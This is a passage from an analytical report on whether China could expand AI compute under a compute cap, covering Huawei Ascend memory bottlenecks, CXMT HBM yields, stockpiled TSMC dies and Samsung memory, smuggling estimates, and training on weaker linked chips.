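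As with stacked logic, one bad layer or joint can ruin the whole stack. If every layer succeeds independently and at the same rate, a producer with a 70% yield on eight-layer stacks succeeds on about 96% of layers, and one with a 25% yield succeeds on about 84%. With twelve layers, their stack yields fall to 59% and about 13%. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 have eight-layer stacks and 96 GB of memory, instead of the twelve-layer stacks and 144 GB that Huawei advertises, partly because CXMT is more likely to manage the shorter stacks.

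### When does a chip wait for data?

A simple model called the roofline shows when slow memory holds a chip back:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The last term is the number of operations the chip performs per byte fetched from memory. Dividing a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the minimum number needed to run at peak speed.

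| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte to stay busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 1.6 | 625 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 4 | 250 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 591 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 8 | 563 |

A language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up 70 GB if each parameter is stored in one byte. The model generates text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all 70 GB but performs only about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. On a 950DT, the reading takes 17.5 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.14, so the chip waits for data more than 99% of the time. It produces about 57 tokens a second, while a 950PR would produce 23.

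Operators get around this by generating text for many users at once, so that each parameter the chip reads serves all of them. In this simple model, it would take 125 simultaneous conversations to keep a 950DT busy and about 310 to keep a 950PR busy. In practice it takes more, because the chip also has to read stored results from the earlier part of each conversation, which it can't reuse for the others. Many recent models also send each token through only a small part of the network. If that part is a sixteenth, it takes 16 times as many conversations to use each parameter equally often.

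Reading a prompt, or "prefill", is much easier on the memory. The chip can process all the tokens together, so a 2,000-token prompt allows about 4,000 operations per byte, well above what either Ascend needs.

Training resembles prefill because the model processes thousands of known tokens at a time. The large matrix multiplications therefore run at nearly full speed even with fairly slow memory, although some smaller steps, such as updating the parameters, do little arithmetic per byte. Reinforcement learning is the exception because the model has to generate its attempts token by token before it can learn from them. A developer that relies on reinforcement learning needs fast memory for training too.

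### Chinese HBM in late 2026

CXMT makes ordinary DRAM on a large scale. Its share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (Chen, 2026). Chen also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that CXMT could process 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, about 15% of the world total. Patel and colleagues had not expected it to reach 490,000 until 2030, so forecasts of its growth have risen quickly.

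Its HBM is much less advanced. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported on 28 October that the company had sent samples of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. The market leader, SK Hynix, has yields of about 70%, compared with CXMT's 20% to 30%. One source told Reuters that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. Four stacks at the HBM3 rate would give a 950DT about 3.3 terabytes a second instead of 4, which is a tolerable loss. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* put mass production in 2027 at the earliest. (Risk production means making chips before the process has fully proved itself.)

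Downing found in November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume. That also includes XMC, a smaller company that Epoch AI assumes will make a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

The source of Huawei's own-brand memory is harder to identify. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote by one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced two "proprietary HBMs" for the Ascend 950, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT, but didn't name a manufacturer for either. In September 2026 Huawei announced that large Ascend 950 systems had entered commercial use (腾讯科技, *华为“韬定律”新进展*, 2026). If those systems contain 950DTs, as Huawei's original design does, Huawei had some fast memory before CXMT planned to start producing HBM3E. That memory could have come from earlier CXMT or XMC output, or from smuggled foreign stacks. The systems may instead contain 950PRs, which would need no HBM3-class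 memory.

Huawei allegedly also makes DRAM itself. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) relays claims that Huawei builds and runs memory factories through a joint venture with SwaySure, a state-controlled company, to secure its own HBM. Huawei denies this. Even if the claims are true, a new factory would face the same stacking problems that CXMT has been working on since 2024.

### Epoch AI's memory model

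Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It begins with forecasts from the research firm SemiAnalysis of how many wafers a month CXMT will devote to HBM at the end of each year:

| End of year | CXMT wafers a month for HBM | Huawei's assumed share of CXMT's HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | – |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 65% |

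Huawei's share falls because other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, are also expanding. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets all of XMC's output. It also assumes five months between the start of a memory wafer and a finished accelerator, so a wafer that CXMT starts in August adds nothing to that year's total. Because of this lag, and because CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026, the estimate for that year falls by three quarters. The result is about 240,000 of the 96 GB 950DTs.

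The yields behind this figure don't look optimistic. A full year at 30,000 wafers a month would be 360,000 wafers, and a quarter of that is 90,000. Huawei's share, with XMC's output added, comes to roughly 77,000. Since 240,000 accelerators contain 23 million GB of HBM, each of those 77,000 wafers would have to provide about 300 GB, or 100 dies of 3 GB. A wafer holds nearly 600 dies of about 110 mm² each, so only about one die in six would end up in a finished accelerator. That fits reasonably well with the yields Reuters reported.

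The timing is more doubtful. Given a five-month lag between starting memory wafers and finishing accelerators, wafers for 2026 accelerators had to be started by the end of July. The HBM3E that CXMT planned to start making in November or December would not reach finished accelerators until April or May 2027. The estimate can therefore be right only if CXMT and XMC made nearly a million working stacks of earlier HBM, which is hard to reconcile with Downing finding no Chinese HBM in volume in late November. The figure of 240,000 is probably too high for 2026, though it may be about right for the twelve months ending in mid-2027.

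An older forecast by Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis seems to support Epoch AI's estimate, but the two aren't independent because SemiAnalysis also supplied Epoch AI's wafer figures. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.

### Six memory wafers for every logic wafer

By the same figures, China's memory supply falls far short of what its logic supply would require. At current yields, a SMIC wafer provides about 20 finished Ascend 950s. Equipping them all as 950DTs takes 1,920 GB of HBM, the output of more than six memory wafers. A 7 nm line running at 20,000 wafers a month would therefore need about 128,000 HBM wafers a month, more than four times what CXMT will probably have allocated to HBM by the end of 2026.

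CXMT has enough wafers in total. SemiAnalysis's forecasts imply that it processes about 350,000 a month, of which HBM takes less than a tenth. It lacks reasonable yields and the equipment for HBM's extra steps. Patel and colleagues thought that CXMT would inevitably convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, and that China could then make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of its wafer capacity. CXMT currently has little commercial reason to hurry, since it made a profit of 54.4 billion yuan on revenue of 118.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from ordinary memory. A government attempting a breakout could order the conversion anyway. Raising stack yields from 25% to SK Hynix's 70% would help as much as adding wafers, because each logic wafer would then need only two or three memory wafers.

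Huawei could also put less memory in each accelerator. A 950DT with two stacks instead of four would have 48 GB and about 2 terabytes a second, and would need 500 operations per byte to be fully used. That is below the H100's 591, so the chip should be adequate for most training. The same HBM would equip twice as many chips, but the developer would have to spread each model over more accelerators, which would increase the traffic between them.

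Huawei's roadmap instead increases memory per unit of compute. The Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, will have 288 GB of memory at 9.6 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). It will have twice the computing power of the 96 GB version of the 950DT but three times the memory. If HBM remained the limit, a state could get 50% more compute from the same memory by continuing to make the 96 GB 950DT.

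### Splitting the gap with Nvidia

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will produce nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei could with Chinese HBM alone. It breaks this gap into differences in how much usable HBM each company has and how much compute each pairs with a gigabyte of HBM.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per GB | 2.7 times | 9 times |
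| Total advantage in compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The first factor shrinks as CXMT and XMC expand and improve their yields. The second grows because Nvidia's chips gain speed much faster than they gain memory. By 2028, more HBM would help Huawei less than it does now, because its chips could do little computation per gigabyte compared with Nvidia's.

The 2028 split depends heavily on Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, whose design isn't final. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB of memory per chip, but reports range from 192 GB to 1 terabyte. At 1 terabyte, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte would be closer to two times than nine, and the total gap would be about 25 times. The gap is also much smaller when measured by memory bandwidth instead of peak speed, at 71 times in 2026 and 32 times in 2028.

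These ratios matter to a state that wants to keep pace with its rivals, but the absolute figures are more useful for assessing a breakout under a cap that has stopped everyone else. Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei in 2028, using only Chinese HBM, is just under a million H100e. A much rougher calculation gives 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, assuming that China's DRAM industry reaches 2 million wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Epoch AI calls that wafer figure optimistic, and some estimates put the 2030 total at 1.4 million.

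### LPDDR-type memory

The simplest substitute is LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones, which CXMT already mass-produces. It doesn't need chips to be stacked and connected through the silicon. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 CXMT unveiled two new LPDDR5X chips of 3 GB each.

Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 950PR probably uses this memory or something close to it, although Xu calls HiBL 1.0 a low-cost HBM. One reason is that the memory modules in a purported photograph of the chip sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The chip's bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second is also only half that of the 910C, which has the same 128 GB of memory. CXMT may have designed a custom memory for Huawei that fits neither label.

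Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for generating text and for training. Patel and colleagues call slower memory unsuitable for leading language models that use modern reinforcement learning, and for serving models on a large scale.

For ordinary training, this seems too pessimistic. The 950PR's memory is slow, but its logic is too, so it needs 625 operations per byte, almost the same as the H100, on which developers have trained many large models. Suppose a fifth of the time in a training run on 950DTs goes to steps limited by memory bandwidth. Those steps would take 2.5 times as long on 950PRs, and the whole run would take 1.3 times as long. A frontier-sized run that would take 52,000 950DTs would then need about 68,000 950PRs. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 750,000 950PRs, so 68,000 is about a month's production.

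Reinforcement learning would slow down more. If half the time went to generating attempts, a run on 950PRs would take 1.75 times as long. A state with both chips could reduce the slowdown by generating attempts on its 950DTs and doing the rest on 950PRs.

Enough slower memory can make up for scarce HBM when chips are generating text. The 750,000 950PRs would have a combined bandwidth of 1.2 million terabytes a second, compared with 960,000 for the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM. But this approach takes more chips and more electricity, and each user gets slower answers.

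LPDDR-type memory therefore removes much of the HBM problem for a state that wants to train one large model, but less of it for a state that also wants to improve the model through reinforcement learning and then run it for millions of people.

### Keeping the model on the chip

Another approach is to replace external DRAM with SRAM, a faster memory that a foundry can build from the same transistors as the logic, right next to the arithmetic circuits. The American company Groq designed its first accelerator this way and had it made on a 14 nm process. The chip holds 230 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 80 terabytes a second, 20 times that of a 950DT. It performs up to 750 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, so it needs fewer than ten operations per byte read from memory to stay busy, which about five simultaneous conversations provide.

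The weakness of Groq's chips is their small memory capacity. The 70-billion-parameter model fits in the memory of one 950DT but would need 305 Groq chips. At 725 mm² per die, that is more than four wafers even if every die works. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 4,350 chips, or 60 wafers. A state with idle 14 nm lines could make enough chips to run a few copies of an important model, and the system would answer very quickly.

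Training is a poor fit for Groq's chip. It typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameters, their gradients (which show how to adjust them) and the running averages that guide the updates. For a trillion parameters that is 16 terabytes, before counting intermediate results. Groq's chip runs 16-bit arithmetic at 188 TFLOP/s, so a system equal to 26,000 H100s would need about 137,000 chips, which together would hold only 31 terabytes. One copy of the model, with its gradients and running averages, would fill half of that memory, and data would constantly have to cross the network connecting the chips.

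Groq has sold computing on these chips, but only for running trained models. None of the Ascend chips on Huawei's roadmap relies on SRAM alone.

### DRAM bonded to 14 nm logic

Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, proposed in 2025 that China bond 18 nm DRAM directly onto 14 nm logic. Wei argued that such a chip could rival Nvidia's 4 nm accelerators and gave figures of 120 TFLOP/s and 2 TFLOP/s per watt.

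Hybrid bonding is a sound way to increase memory bandwidth. In an ordinary accelerator, all data from HBM enters through the edges of the logic die. Doubling the width of a square die quadruples its area, and so its computing circuitry, but only doubles the length of its edges. Hybrid bonding connects the memory across the whole face of the die, so bandwidth can grow as fast as computing power. China also has relevant experience, because YMTC already bonds the memory cells of its flash chips to separately made control circuits. Chen cites reports that Samsung has licensed YMTC's patents.

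Wei's performance figures need more caution. A speed of 120 TFLOP/s is nearly the same as that of Nvidia's V100, so a frontier-sized run would again take more than 200,000 chips. The power figure is remarkable, because at 2 TFLOP/s per watt the chip would draw only 60 watts, a fifth of what the V100 draws. That efficiency falls between an H100's 1.4 TFLOP/s per watt in 16-bit arithmetic and its 2.8 in 8-bit. Shorter connections save energy on moving data, but they don't make 14 nm arithmetic circuits more efficient. The design should therefore perform best at generating text, which is mostly moving data, and worst at training.

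Capacity is a limit here too, though a much looser one than with SRAM. If the DRAM were as dense as today's HBM, one layer over a 400 mm² die would hold roughly 11 GB. The 70-billion-parameter model would need seven such chips, and probably more with 18 nm DRAM. More layers would help, but each one adds another chance of failure and traps more heat, which makes DRAM lose its charge faster.

No accelerator of this kind is available in volume, and Huawei plans no stacked Ascend before 2030. For a breakout this decade, the realistic sources of memory are CXMT's HBM, any foreign HBM the state can still obtain, and LPDDR.

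## How far have stockpiles of foreign dies and memory carried domestic production?

Epoch AI's figures imply that nearly every Ascend accelerator Huawei made in 2025 used foreign HBM, and many also had logic dies from TSMC. Most of these parts came from stockpiles China had built by the end of 2024, which held about 2.9 million TSMC dies and about 13 million HBM stacks, the latter mostly from Samsung.

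### The TSMC die bank

A die bank is a stock of finished but unpackaged logic dies. Huawei built one with TSMC dies ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, even though US export controls bar TSMC from making chips for Huawei. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die. The die matched a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo, according to a Reuters report carried in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

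*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) initially described the leak, thousands of wafers, as small compared with what SMIC was making. By April 2025, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, put the number of matching chips at nearly three million and thought they had probably gone to Huawei. Patel and colleagues later gave a figure of more than 2.9 million dies.

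The larger figure is consistent with what Huawei reportedly paid. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024. At CSET's estimated price of $9,346 per wafer, that would buy about 53,500 wafers. Each wafer holds about 80 dies of this size, and about 63% of the dies should work at TSMC's defect density, which gives 2.7 million good dies.

A 910C uses two of these dies. If 80% of packages survive assembly, 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.16 million 910Cs, or about 930,000 H100e. SMIC would need more than 200,000 wafers to make that many 910Cs, which is about ten months of output from its whole 7 nm line by CSIS's count.

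After the teardown, TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. The US Commerce Department ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping to China any chips at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei. Reuters' sources said TSMC might be fined $1 billion or more, since the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with the investigation.

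In 2026, American politicians were still trying to prevent a repeat. Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that two senators wanted tighter rules to stop foundries making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A member of the House called on the government to enforce an existing rule that requires chipmakers to check their customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

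Huawei was still using the die bank in 2025, when TechInsights found TSMC dies in several 910C samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Notebookcheck reports that TSMC said this was the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that production had since stopped. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* reports that the memory was HBM2E, an older generation. A few samples are not enough to estimate what share of all 910Cs had foreign dies, and SMIC was also making dies for the chip.

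### Thirteen million stacks of memory

More than half of the memory arrived in the month before US export controls took full effect. The US government announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and gave sellers until 31 December to comply fully. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks to China in total, 7 million of them between those dates. Other suppliers and routes bring the overall total to 13 million.

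Buyers had much more than a month to prepare, because officials and the press had long been discussing the restrictions. Samsung was also keen to sell. Patel and colleagues explain that it had failed to get its HBM into Western accelerators, so it sold to Chinese customers, who passed the memory on to Huawei.

Each 910C uses eight memory stacks, so at a packaging yield of 80%, 7 million stacks are enough for 700,000 accelerators, or 560,000 H100e. That is slightly more than the whole covert project in *Plan A*, and the stacks were stockpiled during a notice period of about four weeks.

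### What is left of the memory?

Epoch AI also starts from 13 million 16 GB stacks and assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It then subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025. About 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each contain 1.2 million stacks, and 610,000 910Cs with eight each contain 4.9 million. At a packaging yield of 80%, making those accelerators used about 7.6 million stacks, including those lost in failed packages. That leaves 2.8 million, enough for another 280,000 910Cs, or about 224,000 H100e.

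The remainder is a fairly small difference between two large numbers, so modest changes in the assumptions move it a lot. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | 910Cs the remaining memory could support |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's baseline | 280,000 |
| Huawei got 70% of the stacks | 150,000 |
| Huawei got all of the stacks | 540,000 |
| 75% of packages survive | 215,000 |
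| 90% of packages survive | 410,000 |
| SemiAnalysis's production figures for all of 2024 and 2025 | about 58,000 |

The last row uses figures from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Epoch AI subtracts only the stacks used in chips from late 2024 onwards. If earlier chips also drew on the 13 million stacks, very little was left by 2026.

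Patel and colleagues also say that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, at eight stacks each. This assumes that every stack goes into a 910C and that no package fails. With Epoch AI's assumptions about Huawei's share and packaging losses, the same stockpile would make 1.04 million 910Cs, or about 830,000 H100e. That is probably the better estimate of what Huawei could make from the stockpile, although in a breakout the government could presumably take the 20% of stacks that Epoch AI assumes went to others.

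### How long does a stockpile last?

A stockpile can support production only until the scarcer part runs out. For each part, the time is:

months of supply = stock / (monthly use − monthly resupply)

At the 2025 production rate that Patel and colleagues estimate, and with a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would use about 1.8 million dies and 7.3 million HBM stacks a year. Without resupply, 2.9 million dies would last 19 months and 10.4 million stacks would last 17 months. The two stocks were therefore quite well matched, but memory became scarcer because SMIC could make more dies while China could make hardly any HBM.

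Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei had memory for. That forecast looks too high, because at CSIS's estimate of 16 good dies per wafer, those dies would have required about 13,000 wafers a month, or two-thirds of the 7 nm line. But if even part of the forecast was right, Huawei may hold a second stockpile of dies, made in China, which it could turn into accelerators fairly quickly if it found more memory.

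If Huawei surged to double its 2025 production rate, the memory stock would last only eight or nine months but would still be enough for the same 830,000 H100e. The faster pace would help in a breakout, where the aim is to have the compute running before other states react.

Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and the TSMC dies by about the middle of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei uses up the stockpile during 2026. Huawei could still have a small reserve after these dates. A frontier-sized training run would take 26,000 H100e, or 32,500 910Cs. Making that many 910Cs would use about 81,000 dies and 325,000 HBM stacks, around 3% of each original stockpile. Outside estimates of Huawei's production are much too rough to show whether it has a reserve of that size.

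### Why old parts don't fit new chips

Huawei can't use the stockpiled HBM2E in its newer accelerators. The 96 GB Ascend 950DT needs four 24 GB stacks of HBM3-class memory. Even if the connections were compatible, four of the old 16 GB stacks would provide only 64 GB of memory and about 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, instead of 4 TB/s.

Huawei can therefore use its old HBM2E memory only in the 910C, which needs large logic dies that SMIC makes at a poor yield. If the TSMC dies ran out before the HBM2E, Huawei would need twice as much SMIC capacity per H100e to use the remaining memory.

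Huawei may not have used up its TSMC dies. If all the accelerators in Epoch AI's account had TSMC dies, they used about 1.9 million, which leaves a million, or enough for 400,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 in 2026. More TSMC dies would remain if SMIC made some of the dies in those accelerators, and fewer would remain if Huawei also used TSMC dies in 910Bs it made earlier in 2024.

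Physical ageing is a smaller problem, since a die bank usually becomes obsolete before it becomes unusable. Moisture and oxygen can damage the exposed metal contacts on a die, but chipmakers routinely keep dies for years in dry, sealed storage.

Packaging capacity also limits how quickly a state can turn stockpiled dies and memory into accelerators. The servers need other chips too. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC also made Huawei's network switches and data-centre processors, and that Huawei was stockpiling the networking equipment. If so, a state with enough accelerators could still run short of the parts that connect them.

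### Smuggled memory

Some foreign HBM has continued to reach China since the controls took effect. To estimate how much, Epoch AI looks at two distributors that allegedly sold restricted memory. It assumes that any revenue above their usual level came from smuggled memory sold at $15 per GB. By this estimate, memory smuggled in 2025 left enough in Huawei's stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs in 2026, raising that year's total from 280,000 to 430,000. Memory smuggled in 2026 is enough for 80,000 950DTs. Epoch AI calls these figures highly speculative and treats them as a scenario.

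Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E and that the 2025 portion went into 910Cs. This is doubtful because the 910C samples that TechInsights examined had HBM2E, and a chip designed for one generation of memory can't necessarily use the next. The total hardly changes if Huawei instead saved that memory for 950DTs. It could equip about 200,000 of them, worth 100,000 H100e, compared with 120,000 H100e for the 910Cs.

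The price is a bigger problem for the 2026 estimate. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker said a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. For a 24 GB stack, that is $167 per GB, or 11 times Epoch AI's figure. If the distributors' prices rose as much, the same revenue would represent less than a tenth as much memory. The distributors' prices may have risen less, since the broker's price includes every middleman's profit.

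At $4,000 each, the four memory stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the whole accelerator. Few companies would want to pay that much for memory for long. A government attempting a breakout would probably pay it for tens of thousands of accelerators, if it could find enough memory.

The same report says Huawei told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some of them to find the memory themselves. This might explain why Downing couldn't identify the source of the HBM in Huawei's products. But The Information relies heavily on anonymous dealers, gives no volumes, and says the extent of the smuggling is unclear. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020. Patel and colleagues, who had exposed the two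 distributors, believed in 2025 that sales through them had since stopped, though other sources might remain.

Smuggling on a much larger scale seems unlikely. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese makers, its output would rise from just under a million H100e to about 11 million. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per GB, which Epoch AI already considers implausible, and more than $400 billion at the broker's price.

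### Smuggled accelerators

Finished accelerators need no further packaging or scarce memory, so a state can use them almost at once. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, which would be roughly a third of the country's total compute. About 480,000 of that total arrived in 2025, three times as much as in 2024.

The median combines two estimates. The first is based on alleged cases of diversion, which total almost 300,000 H100e, adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its median is 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The second is the number of sellers in China multiplied by how much each one probably sells, which gives 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

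The largest uncertainty in the first estimate is the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Two cases also make up almost 90% of the alleged total, and most of the allegations have not yet been proven in court.

An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and politics, estimated a lower median of 452,000 H100e, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The two results are close, but they confirm each other less than independent estimates would, because the ChinaTalk estimate builds on an earlier CNAS estimate for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed much of its second method from the same CNAS work.

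Epoch AI's median and the 830,000 H100e that Huawei could make from its share of the stockpiled memory total about 1.5 million H100e. China could not have produced nearly that much from its own parts in the same period. But most of this compute is already in commercial use, so in a breakout the government would have to take it from companies that rely on it.

### Stockpiling before a cap

A compute cap would probably come with more notice than the HBM controls did, because governments would have to negotiate it first. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that states expecting a ban on advanced AI development might stockpile compute beforehand to keep some unmonitored capability after it took effect. Barnett also considers new chip production much easier to track than chips already sold, so inspectors would find a stockpile built before the cap harder to track than new production.

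Belfield took a more reassuring view in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), arguing that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them outdated within years or even months, and that a company that loses access to new chips will soon be unable to compete at the frontier.

This is a good argument while the frontier keeps advancing. The world's AI compute is growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, so a fixed stockpile loses about 90% of its share of the total in two years. But if a cap stopped that growth, the stockpile would keep the share it had when the cap took effect. Algorithmic progress would also let the same chips do more over time, and Barnett cites estimates of its pace that range from 3 to 60 times a year.

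Huawei's experience partly supports both views. The HBM2E was already old when Samsung sold it, but Huawei still used it in its best accelerator of 2025. A year later, it no longer fitted the new design. A state could keep making the old design if it only wanted to exceed a fixed limit, but it would need new parts to keep up with its rivals.

Parts are also cheaper and easier to store than finished systems. At $15 per GB, the 13 million stacks would have cost about $3 billion, and the TSMC dies cost about $500 million. Finished H100s equivalent to the 830,000 H100e that Huawei's share could produce would cost over $20 billion. Without packing material, all 13 million stacks would fill about a cubic metre, and they need no electricity or cooling. A million 910Cs assembled from the parts would draw about 1 GW when switched on. A cap on finished accelerators alone would not cover the parts until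 they were assembled.

Chinese companies have also stockpiled chipmaking equipment ahead of expected controls. Patel and colleagues report that Japan and the Netherlands often match new US controls six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to order years' worth of tools. CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected Washington to put it on a restricted list, but Washington did not. In a long breakout, stockpiled tools could matter more than stockpiled dies and memory, because the tools can keep producing chips for many years.

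## Can weaker chips be joined to train frontier models?

On paper, two half-speed accelerators equal one H100. In training they usually do less, because the developer has to split the work more ways and the chips spend more time exchanging data and waiting for one another. The loss shows up in the utilisation, which developers usually report as model FLOP utilisation (MFU):

MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak speed per chip)

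Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks (the experts). Only the parameters that a token passes through are active.

Training runs on powerful chips can also have a low MFU. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for a pretraining run on Nvidia B300s, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

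### How developers divide the work

Large training runs usually combine several of these four methods:

| Method | What each chip does | Effect of slow links |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Works on different data from the others, using its own copy of the model or a share of one, then averages the updates | Moderate, because the exchange is large but happens once per update |
| Tensor parallelism | Computes part of each large matrix multiplication | Severe, because chips exchange results within every layer |
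| Pipeline parallelism | Holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next chip | Mild, but chips wait for work to reach them |
| Expert parallelism | Holds some of the experts and receives the tokens sent to them | Severe if the experts are on different servers |

*Pangu Ultra* (2025), from Huawei's Pangu team, describes a typical arrangement for a training run on 8,192 Ascend chips. Each server held eight chips with fast direct connections, while the links between servers carried only 200 gigabits a second. The team used tensor parallelism within each server and pipeline parallelism across groups of eight servers, so each copy of the model took up 64 chips and the cluster held 128 copies. The slow links are a handicap of the older Ascend servers. In the test clusters of *MixServe* (2026), the links between Nvidia H20 servers were twice as fast as those between Ascend 910B servers.

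Pipelines also show why the number of chips matters. While the first data moves down the pipeline, the later chips have nothing to do, and the early ones run out of work at the end. The idle share is:

idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)

Here p is the number of pipeline stages and n is the number of batches that each copy processes per update. Pangu Ultra had eight stages and 16 batches per copy, so its chips would have been idle 30% of the time. With chips half as fast, the team would have needed 256 copies to keep the same pace. Each copy would then get only eight batches, and the idle share would rise to 47%. Using more data per update would avoid this, but beyond a certain point the extra data improves the model little.

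The team reduced the idle time by giving each chip six separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block, so work reached every chip sooner. This divided p − 1 by six and cut the idle share to 6.8%. With half-speed chips, the idle share would still be about 13%.

Small memories force a developer to split the model further. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 25.6 terabytes during training. The Ascend 910C has 64 GB for each of its two dies, so the model would fill 400 dies before the chips stored any intermediate results. (*Ascend to Science* and some other papers give the 910C's figures per die, so a reported "chip" may be only half an accelerator.)

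### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, using copper cables within racks and optical cables between them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the hardware as fully peer-to-peer, but the paper is about running models, not training them.

According to Epoch AI, each chip can send 400 GB/s to the others, and the network is non-blocking, so all the chips can do so at once. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack at 900 GB/s each.

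| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 with B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Peak 16-bit speed | about 300 PFLOP/s | 162 PFLOP/s |
| Bandwidth per chip | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Bandwidth per PFLOP/s | about 510 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Power of the accelerators alone | up to about 384 kW | 72 kW |

CloudMatrix has 1.9 times the speed of the Nvidia rack but draws up to 5.3 times the power, assuming at most 1 kW for each 910C and 1 kW for each B200. The power comparison excludes the networks, which probably widen the power gap.

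The bandwidth comparison is more favourable to Huawei. A 910C has slightly more bandwidth per operation than a B200 because it computes so much more slowly. Huawei's fast network also keeps its full speed across all 384 chips in a CloudMatrix system, while traffic that leaves Nvidia's rack drops to 100 GB/s per chip. But a frontier-sized run would need 32,500 910Cs, which would fill 85 CloudMatrix systems, and data moving between systems has to use a separate, ordinary network.

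### The 8,192-chip SuperPoD

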